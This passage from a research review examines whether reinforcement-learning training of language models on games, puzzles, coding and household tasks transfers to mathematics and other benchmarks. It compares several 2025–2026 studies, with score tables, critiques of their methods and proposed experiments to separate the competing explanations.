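Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the agent has to process each turn in the training environment and how hard the training task is to plan. Sokoban scores 3,114 on their measure of information and ALFWorld 1,572. They estimate planning difficulty from how often and how quickly an untrained agent reaches the goal. Realism and similar wording mattered less.

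Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but the researchers also tested the first property directly. When they added irrelevant details to the text the agent sees, without changing the task, transfer improved. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills, though it did not always raise the score on the training task. This fits the Blocksworld results of Hu and colleagues, where the model trained with reasoning did better in both test formats than the one trained without it.

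The starting models in this study had already been trained on benchmark tasks, because the original Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld. The researchers first gave it 20 updates of WebShop training and, for some experiments, expert demonstrations from SciWorld. The demonstrations protected performance on the tasks they covered but weakened transfer to other tasks. The study therefore mostly measures how well a model keeps agent skills it already has. The researchers also had to describe the Sokoban board by coordinates, because training on the usual grid drawing produced no meaningful progress.

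### Transfer from more realistic tasks

VPR, CAST and *LMGAME-BENCH* did not test game-trained agents on real software projects. Studies that trained agents on more realistic work tested them on such projects and found larger gains.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks that their employer, Surge AI, had built. The reward was the share of new requirements that the program met, or zero if the agent broke a working feature.

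| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in software projects) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding new features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line work) | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems over hours) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Success also rose from zero to 7.6% on a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3. Two of the benchmarks used agent programs that were not used in the model's training, so the model had not just adapted to one set of prompts and tools. Each score for the trained model comes from one run, and the SWE-Marathon gain is only four tasks, but the combined improvement is statistically significant.

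This is fairly near transfer, since the training and evaluation tasks both involve programming. It also shows that partial credit can lead to full success when failed attempts are nearly correct. Before training, the typical failed DeepSWE attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Many of these programs needed only a few corrections, and training taught the model to make them. A WebShop agent that earns most of its partial marks just by buying something is probably much further from success.

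An earlier study from the same group, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), tested transfer between less similar tasks. It trained a model on long office tasks that required several tools but no software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more tasks if the test used the same 731. Scores also rose by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, and by 3.5 points on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Scores fell slightly on two parts of BFCL-V4, including the one on hallucination.

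Office work and programming both require an agent to read long documents, call tools and check its own results. Sokoban requires none of these, which may be why training on games transfers less. But the models also differ greatly in size, and none of these studies trained the same model on both games and office tasks with equal computation.

### A stronger model in place of the solver

A solver can't work out the best reply to an unhappy customer, so in the revised version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues tried replacing it with a stronger language model. Because this experiment involved no training on games, it tests whether their method works outside games, not whether game skills transfer.

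They used τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to resolve the problem while following company policy. They trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail cases. At each step, the expert model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, generated three actions, and the program scored Qwen3-8B's action on the same scale as in the games, with +1 for matching any of the three. For tool calls, the program required an exact match after standardizing the format. For messages to the customer, another language model judged whether the meaning matched, so this part of the reward is not strictly verifiable.

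The expert also saw information hidden from the agent, including the customer's full situation and the actions that would resolve the case. Yuan and colleagues trained only on the 88 cases that the expert solved in all four runs. Their held-out tests include the cases the expert failed, so these tests differ from the official ones.

Each pair of figures below gives the average success rate over three attempts, followed by the share of cases the agent solved all three times.

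| Cases | Before training | GRPO | VPR with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, held out (23) | 26.1% / 13.0% | 34.8% / 17.4% | 46.4% / 30.4% |
| Retail, held out (53) | 41.5% / 20.8% | 43.4% / 28.3% | 55.3% / 32.1% |
| Telecom, not trained on (114) | 20.2% / 7.0% | 13.5% / 0.0% | 22.5% / 4.4% |

Across the held-out airline and retail cases, the VPR model succeeded in 120 of 228 attempts and the GRPO model in 93. This gap is too large to be explained by variation between attempts alone. But GRPO received only the final result, while VPR used guidance from a stronger model that had seen the solution. The comparison shows that such guidance helps, but not that VPR is the best way to use it. Training the smaller model to copy the stronger model's actions might have worked just as well.

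VPR barely changed the results in telecom, an area the agent had not practised. The agent succeeded in 77 of 342 attempts, up from 69, but the number of cases it solved on all three attempts fell from eight to five. After GRPO, it succeeded in 46 attempts and solved no case all three times. As in the CAST experiments, training on outcomes alone made the model worse at an unfamiliar task, and guidance on each action prevented most of that loss.

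## What might carry over from games to other problems

Sokoban contains no algebra, so if practice at Sokoban raises a model's algebra score, something more general than skill at the game must have carried over. There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What carries over | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable steps | Methods such as splitting a problem into cases, ruling out options, weighing odds and checking answers | These steps become more common outside the games, and scores rise most on problems that need them |
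| Existing skills | Nothing new, but the model more often uses methods it already had | Many kinds of training help about equally, and the untrained model catches up when it gets many attempts |
| Answer format | Finishing within the length limit and stating a readable answer | The gain disappears against a baseline tested with a suitable prompt and enough room |
| Game habits | Only ways of playing the game | Game scores rise while other scores stay level or fall |

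Benchmark scores alone rarely distinguish these explanations, so some researchers have also studied the reasoning that models write down.

### Counting patterns in poker and mathematics

In the SPIRAL study, Liu and colleagues compared 290 games of Kuhn Poker, mainly wins, with 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems, taken from the start, middle and end of training. They showed samples to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it to name any patterns that kept recurring, without giving it a list to look for. Three patterns appeared in both poker and mathematics. GPT-4.1 then marked every game and solution that contained a clear example of each. Late in training, the shares were as follows:

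| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that case analysis transfers almost perfectly from poker to mathematics, because it appears at similar rates in both. Those rates don't show that the habit came from poker, since many competition problems call for case analysis anyway. The change in mathematics solutions during training is better evidence, but it could also have other causes. For example, a base model that learns to write complete solutions will include more steps of every kind.

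The method was also biased towards finding transfer. In later prompts, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to calculate transfer rates, explain why some patterns transfer well and pick the clearest examples. They checked some of its classifications by hand.

Counting how often a pattern appears doesn't show that the model used it correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates the average of A + BC + DEF over all orderings of six numbers. It multiplies the average of B by the average of C, which is invalid because the two aren't independent, since the same number can't be in both positions. In another example, the "cases" are only headings for the three parts of a question.

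If games teach reusable steps, different games should teach different ones. Liu and colleagues trained three models, one each on Tic-Tac-Toe, poker and negotiation, and had them play new games against each other. The Tic-Tac-Toe model won 56.0% of its games of Snake, which involves moving around a grid, and the poker model won 91.7% at Pig Dice, which involves deciding when to stop rolling. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the three did almost equally well, winning 26% to 28% at Snake and 98% to 99% at Pig Dice. An instruction-trained model without this game training won 25% at Snake and 98% at Pig Dice.

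The three models also scored within a point of each other on MATH-500, OlympiadBench, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. If poker had taught probability and Tic-Tac-Toe had taught spatial reasoning, the models' strengths should have differed more. The similar scores fit better with the games bringing out existing skills or improving answer format, since any of the games could do that. STRATAGEM's lead over its rerun of SPIRAL is better evidence that models learn reusable steps, because both used the same games, although STRATAGEM's judge may have rewarded a style of writing.

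### What puzzle training did to a model's reasoning

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil and colleagues classified reasoning steps in more detail. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model, only on four kinds of grid puzzles. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, then used reinforcement learning to reward solved boards, with partial credit for correct cells.

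A program split each response into passages of about 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Two DeepSeek models labelled 35,000 passages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on these labelled passages. The nine labels are plan, setup, enumerate, hypothesize, compute, check, backtrack, summarize and other.

The table shows how the model approached OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The first two columns give the number of steps per response. The longest run is the largest number of consecutive setup, compute and check steps.

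| Model | Hypothesize | Backtrack | Longest run | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After copying solutions | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| Same, with a novelty bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 3.2% | 36.0% |

Training the model to copy puzzle solutions led it to form hypotheses and backtrack in mathematics too. Reinforcement learning then made its calculations longer but removed most of these steps. On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracking each fell by at least 95% within 20 updates, while the model solved more boards. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that trying alternatives wastes effort once the first approach to a puzzle usually works. The first approach to a hard mathematics problem often fails, and a model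 that no longer backtracks does not try another.

Their remedy is a bonus for unusual solutions, given only if they are correct. The program uses the model as it was after copying to find the 100 least likely tokens in each correct response, and averages how unlikely they are. It compares this average with those of the other correct responses to the same puzzle. A response 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean gains 0.15, and one that is 1 standard deviation below loses 0.10. The bonus can't exceed 0.2.

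The bonus restored backtracking and some of the hypotheses, but the evidence that it improved mathematics is weak. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version never solved, but failed on nine that the ordinary version solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in four. The researchers also reported the bonus model at the checkpoint where it did best in mathematics, which tilts the comparison in its favor.

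Recovering from a failed approach doesn't explain most of the new solutions, either. On those 16 problems, 24 of the bonus model's 512 attempts were correct, and only three of the 24 combined hypothesizing with backtracking, which is what the researchers count as recovery. The model's better mathematics also didn't come with better puzzle play, since it averaged 56.8% over the four kinds of puzzle, compared with 63.8% without the bonus.

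The clearest gain came from training the model to copy DeepSeek's solutions, which raised its single-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 9.4% to 27.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 29.6%, or 28.5% with the bonus. The copied solutions contained no mathematics problems, so the gain supports the idea that the model learned reasoning steps it could reuse. But the model also learned to reason at much greater length, with about 20 labelled passages per response on OlymMATH-Hard instead of three. Copying DeepSeek's answers to other questions might have worked equally well. In the GameSmith experiments, copying solutions to non-game problems worked nearly as well as copying solutions to games.

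If training only made the model use existing skills more often, the original model should have caught up when it had 32 attempts. But it solved 16 problems, while the bonus model solved 36. This is evidence against the strictest version of that explanation, although 32 attempts may be too few for a model that writes such short answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because an appendix table lists no correct attempts by the original model on these problems.

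### Deducing and guessing

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied whether a model that has learned to deduce answers still does so on unfamiliar problems. They gave the model a short program that turns one string of digits into another, and a target output, and asked for inputs that produce it. Suppose the program takes two digits and writes their difference twice, and the target is 22. A model that uses what they call derivation works out that the digits must differ by 2, and answers 20, 31 or 42. One that uses enumeration tries whole strings such as 00, 01 and 02 until one works.

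The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programs where several inputs give the same output, and rewarded only the answers and their format. On new programs of similar difficulty, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On programs whose output is longer or shorter than the input, it scored about 5% and used derivation only about half the time. In most failures on the harder tests, the model kept guessing until it reached the length limit.

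Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems with exactly one correct input. These were no harder overall and resembled the tests less, since the tests ask for several inputs. Averaged over three training runs, the results on the length-changing programs were as follows:

| Training problems | Score | Responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct inputs | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with only one correct input | 21.7% | 93.3% |

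They argue that guessing earns a reward less often when only one answer is correct. If only one of the million six-digit strings is right, guessing a whole string almost never succeeds, while each digit the model deduces cuts the possibilities tenfold. When many strings are right, guesses succeed more often and training reinforces them. Adding more programs with several correct inputs did not help, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Shorter length limits and extra restrictions on the digits also led the model to derive answers more often, as their theory predicts.

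The first model seems to have chosen its method very early. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would derive or guess, using its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. For the model trained on both kinds of problem, the classifier beat chance only after the model had started to analyze the program.

These results support the idea that models can learn reusable steps. However, a model may learn a sound method and abandon it when the problem changes, much as it might abandon a habit learned in a game. Using the right method also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the better model still failed most of the hardest problems. In an audit of its responses to the harder tests, about a quarter contained mistakes in carrying out the method, such as faulty arithmetic. Similarly, training on Sudokus with a single solution should encourage deduction, but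 the model might not use it on other problems.

Pang and Wang also tested their models on mathematics, although they don't claim their problems are good training for it. The average score on six benchmarks was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on problems with several correct inputs, and 39.8% after training on both kinds. One AIME problem requires finding every number base *b* above 9 for which *b* + 7 divides 56. The model trained on both kinds checked all the divisors of 56 and found both bases, while the other checked only the divisors of 7 and missed one. However, most of the gain in the average comes from nine more correct answers on the 100 AIME and AMC problems, each attempted once.

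Their final experiment used Sokoban. Ordinary training made the model worse over time, as in the RAGEN experiments. They then added an equal number of smaller boards that counted as solved only if the model used at most two more moves than the shortest solution, and training went better. A tight move limit makes it harder to succeed by wandering, just as a single correct answer makes it harder to succeed by guessing. Pang and Wang acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because Sokoban play doesn't divide clearly into derivation and enumeration. The smaller boards may also have helped by giving the model more successes to learn from. They tested the model only on Sokoban, so the result doesn't show whether careful play carries over to other tasks.

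### Copied answers and the model's own

A model's training method may matter as much as the tasks it practises. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and instruction following. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in the other areas.

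In controlled experiments that used only mathematics data, reinforcement learning preserved or improved other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model wrote the answers it trained on. Training on a model's own responses, called on-policy training, transferred better with both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Copying answers from elsewhere changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more.

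The SPIRAL results fit this account. Copying another model's games lowered the benchmark averages of the two models that could already reason well, while self-play raised them slightly. Weaker models gained from copying, as in the puzzle experiments of Maniparambil and colleagues, probably because they had more to learn from the teacher's reasoning. Copying can therefore teach a model skills it lacks, but it can also disturb the skills it already has.

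On-policy training mainly protects what the model can already do, so any gains that carry over are more likely to come from existing skills than from newly learned steps. This would also explain why the content of the games often seems to matter so little.

### From household chores to science questions

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from an agent task to exams. They trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's household chores. At each step of an expert's solution, the model saw the expert's action and one proposed by an untrained model, in random order. It reasoned about the two and earned a reward for picking the expert's. The expert's action served the same purpose as a solver's move in games.

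They then gave the trained models mathematics and science questions. The table shows average scores over three test runs.

| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, not told to reason | 78.6% | 42.9% |
| Untrained, told to think step by step | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Copying expert actions | 87.0% | 44.6% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| Choosing between actions | 87.7% | 53.4% |

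Training the model to choose between actions gave the highest scores, but it answered only about four more questions correctly on each test than the untrained model did when told to think step by step. Each gain is less than two standard errors, so both could be due to chance. Telling the untrained model to think step by step added more than eight points on each test.

Training the model to copy expert actions on household tasks lowered its GPQA-Diamond score by almost seven points, far more than chance would explain. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks then restored the score. Household tasks can't teach graduate physics, so the model must have kept its knowledge of science after the copying stage but stopped using it well. This is strong evidence that training on an unrelated task can change how well a model uses skills it already has.

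Liu, Liu and colleagues also used 400 new pairs of actions to test whether the written reasoning affected the choice of action. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.8% without any. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with a plausible but wrong argument, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The reasoning therefore influenced the choice, but the model could make most of the right choices without writing any, and counting reasoning steps can't show either of these things.

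### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether models reuse reasoning steps from games by giving them new mathematics problems, sorted in advance by the method they require. A program could generate thousands of problems that require splitting into cases and thousands of similar length that require only direct calculation. They would then compare a model with no Sudoku training, one trained on Sudoku with rewards from a solver, and one rewarded for any legal move.

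If Sudoku teaches case analysis, the model trained with the solver should improve more on problems that need case analysis than on calculations, and more than the model rewarded for any legal move. If training only improves answer format, the two trained models should gain about equally on both kinds of problem. If the model could already do case analysis before training, telling the untrained model to consider every case should close most of the gap between it and the solver-trained model. If the model learned only habits specific to the game, its scores should not rise on either kind of problem.

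If there are 4,000 problems of each kind and the models solve about half of them, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point difference, provided that the researchers repeat each kind of training several times.

Researchers could also change the reasoning steps directly. They could stop a response just before it splits into cases and make the model calculate straight to an answer. If the gain depends on case analysis, it should then disappear. They could also paste the trained model's list of cases into the untrained model's response. If the untrained model then solves the problem, it could already handle each case and had only failed to list them.
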